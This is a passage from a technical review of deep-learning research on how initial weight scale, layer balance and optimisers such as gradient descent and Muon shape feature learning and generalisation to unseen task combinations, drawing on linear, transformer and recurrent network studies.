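| Spectral gradient descent | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1 (complete) |
| Spectral gradient descent, very noisy gradients | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.18 |

Under gradient descent, a smaller start widens the gap between the times at which the two channels are learned. If both start at 0.00000001, they are half learned at times of about 2.5 and 9.2. Under spectral gradient descent, the same change shifts each channel's half-learning time by only 0.01, because the fixed-size steps move both channels away from zero immediately. Shrinking the initial weights further therefore doesn't make spectral gradient descent learn the strong channel first.

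### The routing task with two training rules

Dragutinović and colleagues compared SGD and spectral gradient descent on the ring of 14 routes, with one random item from every trained route in each batch. Both reached zero training error. SGD found the shared solution, and its hidden matrix had an effective rank of about 4. Spectral gradient descent memorised the trained routes, and its hidden matrix had many weak channels and a much higher effective rank.

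The proposed explanation is that spectral gradient descent rescales each gradient to a fixed size, which removes P, the number of tasks a pathway serves, from the equations for the race between pathways. The winner then depends on other things, such as the random initial weights.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate for the ring, though the paper does not do so. The ring can be written as a 7 × 7 grid with 1 for each trained route and 0 for each untrained one. As in the two-by-two grid, gradient descent at first behaves as if the untrained cells were 0, so the strength of each channel in this grid measures how strongly the data support that way of connecting the domains. The strengths are 2, 1.80, 1.80, 1.25, 1.25, 0.45 and 0.45. The strongest channel is the shared code, because it treats all domains alike, while the other six distinguish between domains.

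Under gradient descent, the shared channel finishes growing first, but its lead is only 11%. By the earlier formula for three matrices, the next-fastest channels grow about tenfold in each matrix before it finishes, so their contribution to the output grows a thousandfold, to about 1000σ₀³. That is 0.001 if σ₀ is 0.01, but 1, as large as a typical target, if σ₀ is 0.1. The shared channel therefore dominates the output only if the initial weights are small.

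Spectral gradient descent grows all seven channels equally, so no channel gains a lead that training could enlarge. A grid made of the shared channel alone, scaled to give 1 on the trained routes, also gives 1 on every untrained route. A grid made of all seven channels at equal strength gives 1 on the trained routes but between −0.36 and 0.25 on the untrained ones. This estimate ignores the random initial weights, so it explains the failure on untrained routes but does not predict the exact outputs.

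The paper's appendix gives no initial scale for the routing network. In the other experiments, the standard deviation was 0.01 for a small image network and 0.01/√(inputs × outputs) for each matrix of a transformer. The theory assumes initial weights close to zero, and the researchers did not vary the scale for either optimiser. Their result is evidence that the optimiser can change the outcome when the data and architecture stay the same, but it doesn't show how the optimiser and the scale interact.

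### Sequences round a cycle

Dragutinović and colleagues also looked for the effect in transformers. An attention layer contains several heads, parallel units with separate weights for reading earlier positions in the sequence. In a simplified linear version, they proved that gradient descent learns one head at a time, after a wait inversely proportional to the size of that head's initial weights. Spectral gradient descent learns all the heads together, in a time that does not depend on the initial scale. In a simulation with 20 heads and a task that needed only two directions, gradient descent activated as many heads as the task required, while spectral gradient descent activated all 20.

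They then trained an ordinary two-layer attention network on sequences that step round a cycle of eight numbers by a fixed skip. With a skip of 2, for example, a sequence runs 1, 3, 5, 7, 1. They trained on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 and tested on −2, which combines a step size and a direction that had each appeared in training. For an 8-by-12 matrix, the formula for the initial weights gives a standard deviation of about 0.001, compared with 0.35 under the usual recipe.

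The network trained with SGD continued the −2 sequences correctly, but the one trained with Muon did not. The result was the same when the researchers held out −1 instead of −2 or used three or four heads per layer. Networks trained with Adam and AdamW also seemed not to learn what the skips had in common. The network trained with Muon still failed when the researchers added weight decay.

SGD succeeded only under narrow conditions. The first layer needed a learning rate five times that of the second, or the network did not learn at all. SGD lost its ability to generalise when the researchers gave the heads a smaller rank, replaced squared error with cross-entropy, or added layer normalisation or fully connected layers. Most language models use cross-entropy, layer normalisation and fully connected layers, so the experiment is weak evidence of how they would behave with SGD.

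If gradient descent succeeds because it learns in stages, imposing stages on another optimiser might help. The researchers first tried this with Muon by ordering the training data. One of their four schedules presented skips of 1 and −1 first, then 3 and −3, and finally 2. None of the schedules helped much. They guess that Muon still activates all the heads at once, so that different heads learn different skips.

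Next they had the optimiser update the first head before the second, and within each head they released the query and key weights, which determine where the head reads from, one row at a time. This worked better than plain training and the network learned the unseen skip, but its success varied greatly with the learning rate. They used AdamW because Muon updates each matrix as a whole, which prevents row-by-row learning. The result suggests that the order in which parts of a network start to learn matters more than the order of the data, but the evidence is weak because it is a single success that depended heavily on the learning rate.

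### Noise from small batches

In an October reply, *From Parallel to Sequential*, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) argue that Muon learns everything at once only if it computes each gradient from the whole dataset. In practice it uses small batches, whose gradients are noisy.

The argument is simplest for a single number, where Muon's rescaling keeps only the sign of the gradient. Without noise, gradients of 4 and 1 both become 1. With random noise of standard deviation 10 added, the sign is often wrong, but less often for the larger gradient. The average sign is 0.31 for a gradient of 4 and 0.08 for a gradient of 1, a ratio of 3.9, so the noise nearly restores the original ratio of 4.

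For two matrices and strong noise, a channel of strength θ with target λ then grows on average as

dθ/dt = √θ (λ − θ),

after a rescaling of time. Under gradient descent the first factor is θ instead of √θ. Strong channels come first again, but the bottom row of the earlier table shows that they get much less of a lead. In deeper networks the factor is θ^(1 − 1/L) for L matrices, which approaches gradient descent's θ as L grows.

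The noise also changes which fit training selects. In the earlier example with two inputs and one training example, training from large weights ended at slopes of 0.40 and 0.80, and training from small weights ended near the sparse fit, with slopes of 0 and 1. If each slope is a product of two weights and the starting weights are very small, the noisy sign rule selects the perfect fit with the smallest sum of |β|^1.5, where β is a slope. That fit has slopes of 0.22 and 0.89, about halfway between the other two solutions. If each slope is a product of 20 weights, the noisy rule almost recovers the sparse fit. In an experiment at that depth, full-batch training reached a low loss with a dense, wrong solution, while training with small batches or added noise found the sparse one.

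Jacobs and Burkholz found a similar pattern in larger networks. An image transformer they trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had a lower effective rank with smaller batches. In a language model with 162 million weights, the total effective rank also rose with batch size, but quadrupling the batch size raised it by only 0.6%.

They did not rerun the routing task, and the original experiment already had some batch noise because each batch contained 14 of the 56 possible training examples. Spectral gradient descent still memorised the routes. The noise may have been too weak, since the theory applies only when it is large compared with the gradient. Weak separation may also not help on the ring, where the shared channel is only 11% stronger than the next strongest channels. Training on the ring with batches of one or two examples would test both possibilities.

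### Data that reward learning everything at once

Learning the strongest structure first helps only if that structure generalises. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. They added a bright pixel to every training image, whose position depended on the digit, so a network could classify the image from either the digit's shape or the pixel's position. They then measured accuracy on images without the pixel.

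At low pixel brightness, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy during training than Muon or Adam, because networks trained with SGD relied on the digit for longer before they picked up the pixel. The ranking reversed once the brightness passed about 3.5 times the original level. The pixel was then the stronger feature and the SGD networks learned it first, so their accuracy fell sharply, while accuracy with Muon hardly changed. The ranking also depended on brightness when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel.

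*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) proves that on data made of several clusters, a two-layer ReLU network learns a straight boundary with gradient descent and a better, curved one with Adam. Gradient descent's simplicity bias is a handicap here. In the paper's experiments, Adam also made networks more robust to misleading features, whereas the pixel test showed the opposite at low brightness. The two results are compatible if the misleading features in the paper's experiments were the dominant ones.

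High rank can also be useful. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on ImageNet with different optimisers. The networks trained with Muon were more accurate on corrupted images than those trained with Adam or SGD, and their frozen features had a higher effective rank and worked better on new classification tasks. In the routing network a high rank was a sign of memorisation, but a network that will later be used for unknown tasks benefits from keeping more directions. The transfer tests involved training at least a classifier on each new task, so they don't contradict the routing result, which was about zero-shot generalisation.

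### Large language models

SGD is not a practical alternative for language models. *When and Why Muon Wins* (2026) compares it with Muon on a model with 1.34 billion weights. After one billion tokens, SGD with momentum had a validation loss of 6.22, while Muon had 3.22. On a small image network, both reached about 91.5% accuracy. The useful comparison for language models is therefore between Muon and Adam, neither of which follows the path of gradient descent.

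There is some evidence that Muon makes language models more prone to memorisation. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, found that models trained with Muon memorised randomly corrupted text better than those trained with AdamW or SGD, but memorised clean text less well. The paper suggests that Muon's full-rank updates make it easy for a model to store examples before it has learned the patterns in them.

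Differences of this kind may be small in ordinary pretraining. In *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4.5 billion weights with six optimisers, including Adam and Muon but not SGD. After about 2,000 steps, changing the optimiser shifted the loss by nearly the same amount on every part of the validation text. In a model with 124 million weights, Muon's loss was about 0.07 below Adam's throughout the text. Even so, the models' weights and internal states became less alike as training went on. Changing the training data, unlike changing the optimiser, changed which parts of the text had relatively high loss.

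This suggests that the choice among optimisers in current use doesn't greatly affect what language models learn. But the validation text came from the same source as the training text, and the agreement weakened on code and scientific papers. Average loss on familiar kinds of text can also hide failures on new combinations, as ordinary test accuracy did for the arithmetic transformers.

### What small weights do without gradient descent

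Small initial weights still matter when the optimiser is not gradient descent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues saw their three phases in transformers trained with AdamW. By the theory above, Adam should lack gradient descent's preference for strong channels. In a deep linear network whose matrices are all diagonal, a simplified form of Adam that keeps only the sign of each gradient follows exactly the same path as spectral gradient descent.

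Batch noise could explain the benefit by restoring part of the preference for strong channels, as it does for Muon in theory. Alternatively, small weights may help regardless of the order of learning, because with any optimiser they force the network to build new features, whereas large weights allow lazy training. The optimiser then influences whether the new features are shared or private.

If that is right, the optimiser and the initial scale have different effects, and the routing network needs a small scale whichever optimiser trains it. None of these studies has trained the same network with several optimisers, each from several initial scales, and tested it on the same held-out combinations. The routing task would be a quick place to start, since Dragutinović and colleagues report that each of their experiments took only minutes on a single graphics processor.

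## Overall scale or balance between layers

The experiments so far mostly changed the initial scale by multiplying every weight by the same number, which also changes how much the layers differ from one another. That difference can affect learning even when networks start with the same output, so "small" may not fully describe the starting weights that lead to good generalisation.

### A difference that training preserves

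Consider a network with one hidden unit, whose output is a(w·x). Here w is the list of weights from the inputs to the unit, and a is the weight from the unit to the output. Let g be the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its remaining error. Gradient flow gives

da/dt = w·g, dw/dt = a·g.

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other. It follows that a² and ‖w‖², the squared length of w, both change at the rate 2a(w·g), so the difference

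δ = a² − ‖w‖²

keeps its initial value throughout training. The number C in the routing network is a difference of the same kind.

Kunin and colleagues separated overall scale from imbalance by setting the length of w to τ/α and the size of a to ατ. The product of the two is τ² for any α, so τ sets the overall scale, while α sets the imbalance, δ = τ²(α² − 1/α²). They call an initialisation upstream if δ is positive, downstream if it is negative, and balanced if it is zero. In an upstream initialisation, the output weight is the larger one, which makes the earlier layer learn faster.

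The table shows three initialisations with the same overall scale, τ = 0.1. The last column gives a/‖w‖, which determines how fast w changes direction for a given error.

| Start | Output weight a | Length of w | Product | δ | Turning speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Balanced | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| Downstream | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | −1 | 0.01 |

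Using different learning rates for the two layers can also create an imbalance. The conserved quantity becomes η_w a² − η_a‖w‖², where η_w and η_a are the learning rates for w and a. Raising the first layer's learning rate, as Dragutinović and colleagues had to do with their attention network, increases this quantity and so moves a network upstream.

Only gradient flow preserves δ exactly. Large steps and noisy batches change it, and weight decay shrinks a² and ‖w‖² at the same percentage rate, which moves δ towards zero.

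### Upstream starts in linear and ReLU networks

In the one-unit linear network, the tangent kernel between inputs x and x′ is

a²(x·x′) + (w·x)(w·x′).

With a strongly upstream initialisation, the kernel's first term dominates and a hardly changes, so the kernel stays constant and learning is lazy, although w may turn completely. With a balanced initialisation, both terms change and learning is rich. With a strongly downstream initialisation, learning is lazy at first, as a adjusts to fit the data as well as the initial direction of w allows. If that fit is not good enough, w then turns slowly, and the delay grows with the size of δ. Kunin and colleagues call this the delayed rich regime.

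The imbalance can also change which perfect fit the network reaches. In the earlier case of a single training example, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 with target 2, Kunin and colleagues' theorem implies that both upstream and balanced starts from tiny weights lead to slopes of 0.40 and 0.80. A strongly downstream start keeps the initial direction of w, so if w initially points along the first input, the network ends with slopes of 2 and 0. The upstream and balanced starts are in different regimes but reach the same solution, so lazy learning does not always produce a different fit.

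ReLU networks behave differently because rotating a hidden unit's input weights w changes which examples activate it. With an upstream initialisation, the hidden units quickly change which examples they respond to. This changes the kernel even though the weights move only a short distance, so learning is both rich and fast. With a downstream initialisation, the units' input weights keep their directions and the network mostly rescales the units' outputs.

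To test this, Kunin and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 50 hidden units to imitate a network with three hidden units. All the trained networks initially output zero. At τ = 0.1, the hidden units in the upstream network aligned closely with the three target directions, while those in the downstream network did not align at all. In a larger sweep of τ and δ, test error averaged over 16 random initialisations was lowest for upstream networks with a small overall scale. The best initialisations therefore had much larger output weights than a balanced network at the same τ.

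Other experiments applied the idea to deeper networks by shrinking the first layer's initial weights. In networks without normalisation layers, the researchers also enlarged the last layer's initial weights to keep the network's initial output the same.

The experiment closest to testing new task combinations used an artificial classification task with nested parts. Each class corresponds to several pairs of symbols, each symbol can be written as several pairs of lower-level symbols, and so on. Test inputs therefore combine familiar parts in new ways, though the researchers drew them at random and did not hold out particular pairs. Changing the balance between layers raised or lowered the number of training examples the network needed.

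A one-layer transformer trained on modular addition generalised to held-out sums much sooner when its embedding, the layer that turns tokens into vectors, started with smaller weights. The embedding contains less than 6% of the network's weights. The difference was in speed, and the networks with balanced layers might have caught up if trained for longer.

### Lazy and rich learning in wider linear networks

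Dominé and colleagues solved the learning of linear networks with many hidden units and outputs. If W₁ is the first weight matrix and W₂ the second, they call a network λ-balanced when

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI.

The left side is the matrix version of δ, and gradient flow preserves it too. A positive λ means the output layer has larger weights. The solution assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and as many hidden units as the smaller of the input and output layers.

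The condition applies to every entry of the matrix. In the four-weight model ab − cd, each hidden unit is balanced on its own when all the weights start at w, because a² − b² and c² − d² are both zero. But the entry that compares the two units, −(ac + bd), equals −2w², which is −200 for w = 10 and −0.0002 for w = 0.01. Since a = b = x and c = d = y, this entry is −2xy, so the product xy that determined the model's solution also affects the balance between its layers. Large random weights are generally unbalanced in the same way, even when all the layers have the same typical weight size.

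If the weights start lined up with the data, a channel with target strength S has a strength s that follows

τ ds/dt = √(λ² + 4s²) (S − s),

where τ is again a time constant. With λ = 0 this is the earlier equation for deep linear networks. With a large λ, every channel learns at the rate |λ|, whatever its strength. The table gives solutions for two channels of strengths 4 and 1, both starting at s = 0.0001.

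| λ | Strong channel half learned | Weak channel half learned | Weak channel's strength when the strong one is half learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 1.8 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.49 |

All four networks start with the same tiny output, but only the first learns the channels clearly one at a time. A small initial output therefore does not guarantee rich learning in a linear network, because one layer may still have large weights. Small weights in every layer keep λ small. If no singular value exceeds 0.01, λ is at most 0.0001, which is negligible next to the channel strengths.

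The sign of λ determines which layer learns the structure of the task. After training, the squared strength of a channel in the first layer is √(S² + λ²/4) − λ/2. This equals S when λ = 0, is nearly proportional to S² when λ is large and positive, and is nearly the same for every channel when λ is large and negative.

In the dataset with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, these formulas give the similarity of the canary's hidden code to the others, as a fraction of its similarity to itself:

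| λ | Canary and salmon | Canary and oak |
|---|---|---|
| Large and positive | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Large and negative | 0 | 0 |

Dominé and colleagues trained networks on the full dataset, then taught them a new feature for one item while keeping the rest of each network fixed. They then checked whether the networks extended the feature to related items. Networks with negative λ did not. Networks with λ = 0 did, and those with larger positive λ did so better, although their kernel hardly changes and they count as lazy. A positive λ helps only if the related items share the new feature.

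The effect of λ also depends on the network's shape. If the network narrows from input to output, only a large positive λ makes learning lazy, while a large negative λ delays rich learning. If it widens, the signs are reversed.

Standard methods for setting random initial weights often create an imbalance between layers. In a network with 784 inputs, 256 hidden units and 10 outputs, a common method sets the variance of each weight to one divided by the number of inputs to its layer. The diagonal entries of the balance matrix then average 10/256 − 1, or −0.96, so the network starts downstream. Dominé and colleagues show that random weights approach λ-balance as the layers widen, because each entry of the matrix gets closer to its average. But if the layers widen in proportion, the number of entries also grows, and the singular values of the matrix of deviations from those averages do not shrink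 to zero. The exact solutions are therefore only a rough guide to networks with ordinary random initial weights.

### Two ways to sort a list

A small difference between layers can determine which algorithm a transformer learns. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, published in October 2026, trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. All the trained networks sorted lists of that length perfectly, but some needed both attention layers, while the others worked just as well after the researchers removed the second.

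Only the networks that used both layers could sort much longer lists. Longer lists drawn from the same range have smaller gaps between neighbouring values. For numbers from 1 to 128, the average gap is 7.6 in a list of 16 and 2.0 in a list of 64. Networks that used only one attention layer had trouble telling close values apart and failed on runs of consecutive numbers even at the training length. In networks that used both, the first layer mostly handled small gaps and the second handled large ones.

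The researchers then changed the initial weights, training 100 networks for each setting.

| Standard deviation, first layer | Standard deviation, second layer | Networks that use both attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

A 20 or 30% difference in scale between the layers was enough to determine the outcome. The researchers suggest that the larger layer develops structure first because its initial gradients are larger. A larger first layer may then solve the task before the second develops structure.

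This seems to contradict the one-unit network, where a larger output weight speeds up learning in the layer before it. The difference probably comes from the architecture. The layers of a simple network multiply one another, so each layer's gradient depends on the size of the others' weights. A transformer layer adds its result to the signal passing through, and its own matrices multiply one another, so enlarging them increases the layer's gradients.

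Changing the overall scale had a less orderly effect. Very large initial weights nearly always led to the method that fails on longer lists, while very small ones led to each method about half the time. At intermediate scales, some values favoured one method and some the other, with no clear trend. The result for very small weights is uncertain because a caption in the paper describes nearly all networks outside a narrow range of scales as using one layer.

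The study tested sorting on longer lists, which contain more of a kind of input that was rare in training. The researchers did not hold out any pairing of parts, so the study does not show that balance between layers decides whether a network generalises to unseen combinations.

One attention layer is enough to sort, yet the networks that used two generalised better, which counts against a simple reading of the complexity account. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the networks that relied on one layer instead did better on longer lists. With two heads in each layer, the trained networks all relied on one layer and still sorted longer lists. The balance between layers can therefore affect which algorithm a network learns, but which algorithm is better depends on the task and the architecture.

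### Reusing, refining and replacing features

Balance can also matter after the first round of training. In February 2026, Anguita and colleagues published a theory of networks that pretrain on one task and then fine-tune on a second. Each input has its own four weights, as in the ab − cd model. After pretraining, the researchers keep the hidden weights and reset the output weights to a chosen size.

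Pretraining in effect gives each input its own initial scale for the second task. In the theory, training selects the perfect fit to the second task with the smallest total penalty. Inputs that the first task used have larger hidden weights, so using them again adds less to this penalty. Each input's penalty grows with its slope at a rate between that of the absolute value (an exponent of 1), which favours using few inputs, and that of the square (an exponent of 2), which favours spreading the solution over many.

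The table applies the formula to two inputs, one that had a slope of 1 after pretraining and one that pretraining did not use. It assumes that fine-tuning starts with output weights of zero and gives each input a slope of 1.

| Initial weights in pretraining | Penalty on the unused input relative to the used one | Exponent for the used input |
|---|---|---|
| Small, with almost all the weight in the hidden layer | 21 | 1.96 |
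| Small and equal (0.022) | 13 | 1.89 |
| Small, with output weights 14 times larger (0.0022 and 0.032) | 2.4 | 1.23 |
| Large and equal (2.2) | 1.0 | 2.00 |

The first two networks strongly favour inputs they already use, but have no preference for using only a few of them. The third favours familiar inputs less and sparse solutions more, so it can refine its features. If the output weights are larger still, pretraining has no influence, and the network replaces its old features with a new sparse set. Pretraining has no influence on the last network either, but that network does not favour sparse solutions. Anguita and colleagues proved that no initialisation can give both the strongest feature reuse and the strongest preference for sparse solutions.

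The best initialisation depends on how the two tasks are related. In comparisons where the pretraining task used 10% of the inputs, strong reuse gave the lowest error if the second task used exactly the same inputs, and learning new features did best if it used entirely different ones. The intermediate regime did best when the second task used only some of the first task's inputs, because the network could reuse pretrained features and select among them. When pretraining had too little data to find the right slopes, larger output weights could help even if the tasks used the same inputs, because they allowed the network to correct its features.

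Part of this effect comes from how the model joins pretraining and fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the researchers add the hidden weights from the positive and negative pathways and use the sum in both. When the output weights start larger, one of the two hidden weights changes sign during pretraining. In the third row of the table, they end at about 0.76 and −0.66, so their sum is 0.10. The squares of the two weights add up to about 1 whatever the initial balance, as long as the initial weights are small, so the balance would matter much less in this model without the addition.

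The experiments on ordinary networks are an important check because they don't include this step. Anguita and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random choices of classes. The networks generalised better after fine-tuning when the initial weights of all but the last stage were smaller than usual. Making all the weights larger reduced accuracy. Shrinking the output layer before fine-tuning helped when the number of training examples was moderate.

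The benefit of smaller initial weights in the early layers persisted when the researchers changed the optimiser to Adam, split the classes 60 to 40, or fine-tuned on photographs of house numbers. However, accuracy did not rise steadily as these weights got smaller, and the differences between individual settings were not statistically significant. The researchers also did not control how many features the tasks shared, so the theory cannot predict which regime should have performed best.

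In a ResNet, shrinking the early weights may work mainly by speeding up learning. The normalisation layers rescale the signals, so the size of the early weights hardly affects the output. However, smaller weights change direction faster for the same gradient. This resembles an upstream initialisation in a ReLU network. Fine-tuning trains the network on the new classes, so the results do not measure zero-shot generalisation.

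### Whether smaller is better

Smaller initial weights remain a good rule for generalising to unseen task combinations, provided that all layers are scaled down together and training still succeeds. The rule does not fully explain why generalisation improves, because none of the experiments that established it varied overall scale and the balance between layers separately.

When every matrix in the routing network starts with the same strength σ₀, the imbalance is C = (M − 1)σ₀², which is 6σ₀² with seven domains. For a target strength of 1, the squared strength of the hidden matrix ends at about 3.7. C is negligible by comparison at σ₀ = 0.01, where it is 0.0006, but exceeds 3.7 at σ₀ = 1, where it is 6. Increasing the initial weights in the sweep therefore also moved the network away from balance.

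Correcting the imbalance between layers would probably not be enough to make the large-weight network generalise to new task combinations. Enlarging the initial hidden matrix by a factor of √7 would make C zero, but the seven input matrices would still be random and unrelated, so the kernel between a trained and an untrained route would still be close to zero. Shared codes require the input matrices to change direction substantially, which equal strengths alone do not cause.

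A similar problem affects the transformers that learned pairs of arithmetic operations. The initialisation rate γ ties the size of a matrix's weights to its number of inputs, so changing γ also changes the balance between wide and narrow matrices. For example, one matrix might have 400 inputs and another 1,600, a common ratio within a transformer layer. At γ = 0.5, the weight vectors of the output units have the same typical length in both matrices. At γ = 0.8, they are a third shorter in the wider matrix. The three phases that the researchers found may therefore depend partly on this balance, although the overall scale changed far more.

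Smaller initial weights are not always better for learning features. ReLU networks learned useful features fastest when the weights in their early layers started small and their output weights started comparatively large. In the sorting task, very small initial weights did not reliably produce the algorithm that works on longer lists, but slightly larger initial weights in the second layer did.

Small initial weights can also make a network less useful for later tasks, because they lead it to discard directions that the first task did not need. Tahir and colleagues showed this for deep linear networks.

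## Networks that must learn for themselves which rule applies

The researchers set the routing network's switches by hand. The transformers that learned pairs of arithmetic operations had no switches, but they still did better on unseen pairs when their initial weights were small. Most of the other evidence on networks without switches comes from recurrent neural networks, which read an input one piece at a time and update a list of numbers, called the hidden state, with each piece. If the input begins with a rule, the network has to carry the rule in that state and apply it to what comes later.

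### A search through 50,000 networks

In *Memorize or generalize?* (2018), Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni trained 50,000 recurrent networks to combine lookup tables. Each table turns every three-digit binary string into another such string, with no pattern to learn. If table g turns 000 into 010 and table c turns 010 into 101, then applying g and then c turns 000 into 101. Each network read the letters of the tables and the starting string, then wrote out the intermediate and final strings. Eight tables gave 64 ordered pairs.

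The researchers first checked that the architecture could do the task. They designed a code for the hidden state that tracked which table came next and which string it should apply to, and trained a network to follow this code. After further training on single tables only, the network was 96% accurate across single tables and pairs combined, although it had never been trained on a pair.

The 50,000 networks had no such help. They trained on a million examples of single tables, then on another million that also included pairs. For each pair, the researchers held out two of the eight starting strings for testing. The networks got 19.6% of the held-out cases right on average, compared with 4.6% for networks whose codes for pairs had no consistent relation to the tables. About 2% of the networks scored above 80%, and 0.75% scored above 90%.

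Liška and colleagues then trained 1,000 more times from an initialisation that had led to perfect generalisation, and 1,000 more times from one of the worst initialisations. The two sets of results looked alike, so the successful starting weights had no advantage. The researchers concluded that the random order of the training examples had made the difference.

All the networks drew their initial weights from the range −0.1 to 0.1, so the experiment compared random draws at a single scale. Its result therefore does not conflict with the effect of initial scale. It shows that chance can matter a lot even at a fixed scale, so comparing scales requires many runs. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) similarly reports that recurrent networks with the same training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

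The test also used new strings for familiar pairs of tables, not new pairs. A network can pass it by treating each pair's code as an arbitrary name, learning from six examples which two tables the name stands for, and applying those tables to the other two strings. The successful networks seem to have worked this way. When Liška and colleagues held out whole pairs in a further experiment, the network did poorly on them.

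### Sixty-four combinations of three rules

The C-PRO (Concrete Permuted Rules) task tests new combinations of rules. Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) used it to compare people with networks in *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*. Each trial presents two stimuli, one after the other. Each stimulus is a coloured bar together with a tone. The bar is red or blue and vertical or horizontal, and the tone is high or low and continuous or beeping. This gives 16 possible stimuli and 256 possible pairs.

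Three rules determine the correct response. The sensory rule specifies a feature, such as red. The logic rule specifies whether both, not both, either, or neither of the two stimuli must have that feature. The motor rule specifies one of four fingers. If the rules are "both", "red" and "left middle", the correct response is the left middle finger for two red bars and the left index finger for anything else. With four rules of each kind, there are 64 combinations, which the researchers call contexts.

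The network receives the rules as input. In the version that Ito and colleagues used, each of the 12 rules had its own input unit, and another 16 units described the stimuli. The network had to learn what the rule units meant and which of its pathways to use.

The task is hard for a network with a fixed representation. The table shows the correct left-hand finger for a trial with two red horizontal bars in eight of the 64 contexts.

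| Logic rule | Sensory rule | Motor rule "left middle" | Motor rule "left index" |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | red | middle | index |
| both | vertical | index | middle |
| not both | red | index | middle |
| not both | vertical | middle | index |

Changing any one rule changes the answer, so this part of the task is an exclusive-or of three rules. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel theory, a lazily trained network's output for an unseen context is a sum of terms that each depend on at most two of the three rules. Every pair of rules in the table occurs once with the answer "middle" and once with the answer "index". The network's outputs for the middle finger must therefore have the same total over the four "middle" contexts as over the four "index" contexts. If training left out all eight contexts, the network could not get all of them right. With fewer held-out contexts, this argument would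 not rule out success as clearly.

Ito and colleagues trained an ordinary feedforward network with two hidden layers from standard initial weights. Its accuracy on new contexts depended heavily on its earlier training.

| Training before the test | Accuracy on new contexts (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|
| 4 contexts | 28.8% |
| Tasks with a single rule, then 4 contexts | 58.0% |
| Tasks with two rules, then 4 contexts | 86.8% |
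| 60 contexts | 96.0% |

People who had practised four contexts scored 84.2% on new ones, but comparing them with the untrained network is unfair to the network. The four contexts had no rules in common, so each rule always appeared with the same two others. If "both" only ever occurs with "red" and "left middle", the network cannot learn from the data which of the three units refers to the logic, which to the colour and which to the finger, whereas people know this from the words. No choice of initial scale could supply the missing information, just as none could connect separate groups of routes in the routing task.

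Ito and colleagues did not vary the initial scale. They mention small initial weights as another way to obtain representations that carry over between contexts, but say that this takes a lot of computation.

### Small and large initial weights on the same task

Chakravarthula, Cole and Ito trained recurrent networks on the C-PRO task from different initialisations (*Task Representational Dynamics for Compositional Generalization During Context-Dependent Cognitive Tasks*, ICLR 2026). Accuracy on unseen combinations of rules ranged from 38% to 90%. Networks with small initial weights (scale 0.01) generalised, while those with large initial weights (scale 3.0) did not develop the internal patterns that accompanied generalisation.

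The motor rule alone determines which hand to use. A network that chose the correct hand and then guessed the finger would score about 50%. The weakest networks scored lower, so they did not reliably apply even this one rule in new combinations.

An earlier study, *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, also used initial scales of 0.01 and 3.0 for the rich and lazy regimes. Its networks classified simple images by horizontal position in one context and by vertical position in the other, and a separate input unit signalled each context. The initial scale strongly affected how much the input weights changed during training, but the output weights changed substantially at every scale. The rich networks ended with lower-dimensional representations than the lazy ones. Both 0.01 and 3.0 are extremes, and ordinary initial weights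 would fall between them.

Chakravarthula and colleagues measured the overall dimensionality of the hidden state, which is the number of independent directions its activity patterns occupy. In the rich networks, dimensionality rose and fell with the phases of a trial. But it explained differences in accuracy between networks only near the end, when the response was due.

The researchers then measured the dimensionality of the stimulus, the context and the response separately. These measures explained accuracy from early in the trial. In the rich networks, the hidden state used many directions for the stimulus while the network was taking it in, and few for the context. The dimensionality of the response rose after the first stimulus, when the answer to some trials is already determined. For example, under the rules "both" and "red", a blue first bar means the answer is "no" whatever comes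 next.

A low-dimensional code for the context should help a network handle unseen contexts. If the network gave each of the 64 contexts its own unrelated pattern, those patterns could vary along as many as 63 directions, and the network would have learned no pattern for an unseen context. If the code were a sum of one vector for each rule, nine directions would be enough, three for each kind of rule. The network could then build the pattern for an unseen context from rules it had already learned. This resembles the shared code for numbers in the routing network, except that here the code represents the instruction.

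This study is the most direct evidence on the puzzle from recurrent networks, because it varied the initial weights, supplied no switches and tested unseen combinations of rules. Chakravarthula and colleagues describe the internal patterns as enabling generalisation, but dimensionality and accuracy are only correlated, and the initial scale could affect each separately. Changing the dimensionality of the context code directly, at a fixed initial scale, would test whether it affects accuracy. The best accuracy was 90%, below the near-perfect results of the routing network, whose switches the researchers had set.

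### New inputs under a single rule

Two other studies varied the initial scale in networks without switches, but each network learned only one rule and was tested on new inputs. The results show whether a network finds the rule, but not whether it can combine that rule with others.

In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks to read a string of zeros and ones and output 1 if the number of ones so far was odd and 0 if it was even. They trained one network on every string of up to ten digits. A perfect solution needs only two states, "odd" and "even", and switches between them at every 1. A network can also memorise the training set by giving each string its own state, but this takes about 2,000 states and does not work for longer strings.

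During training, the network first built the large tree of separate states. States began to merge at about the time the training error reached zero. When enough had merged, the network suddenly became accurate on strings of every length, including 10,000 digits.

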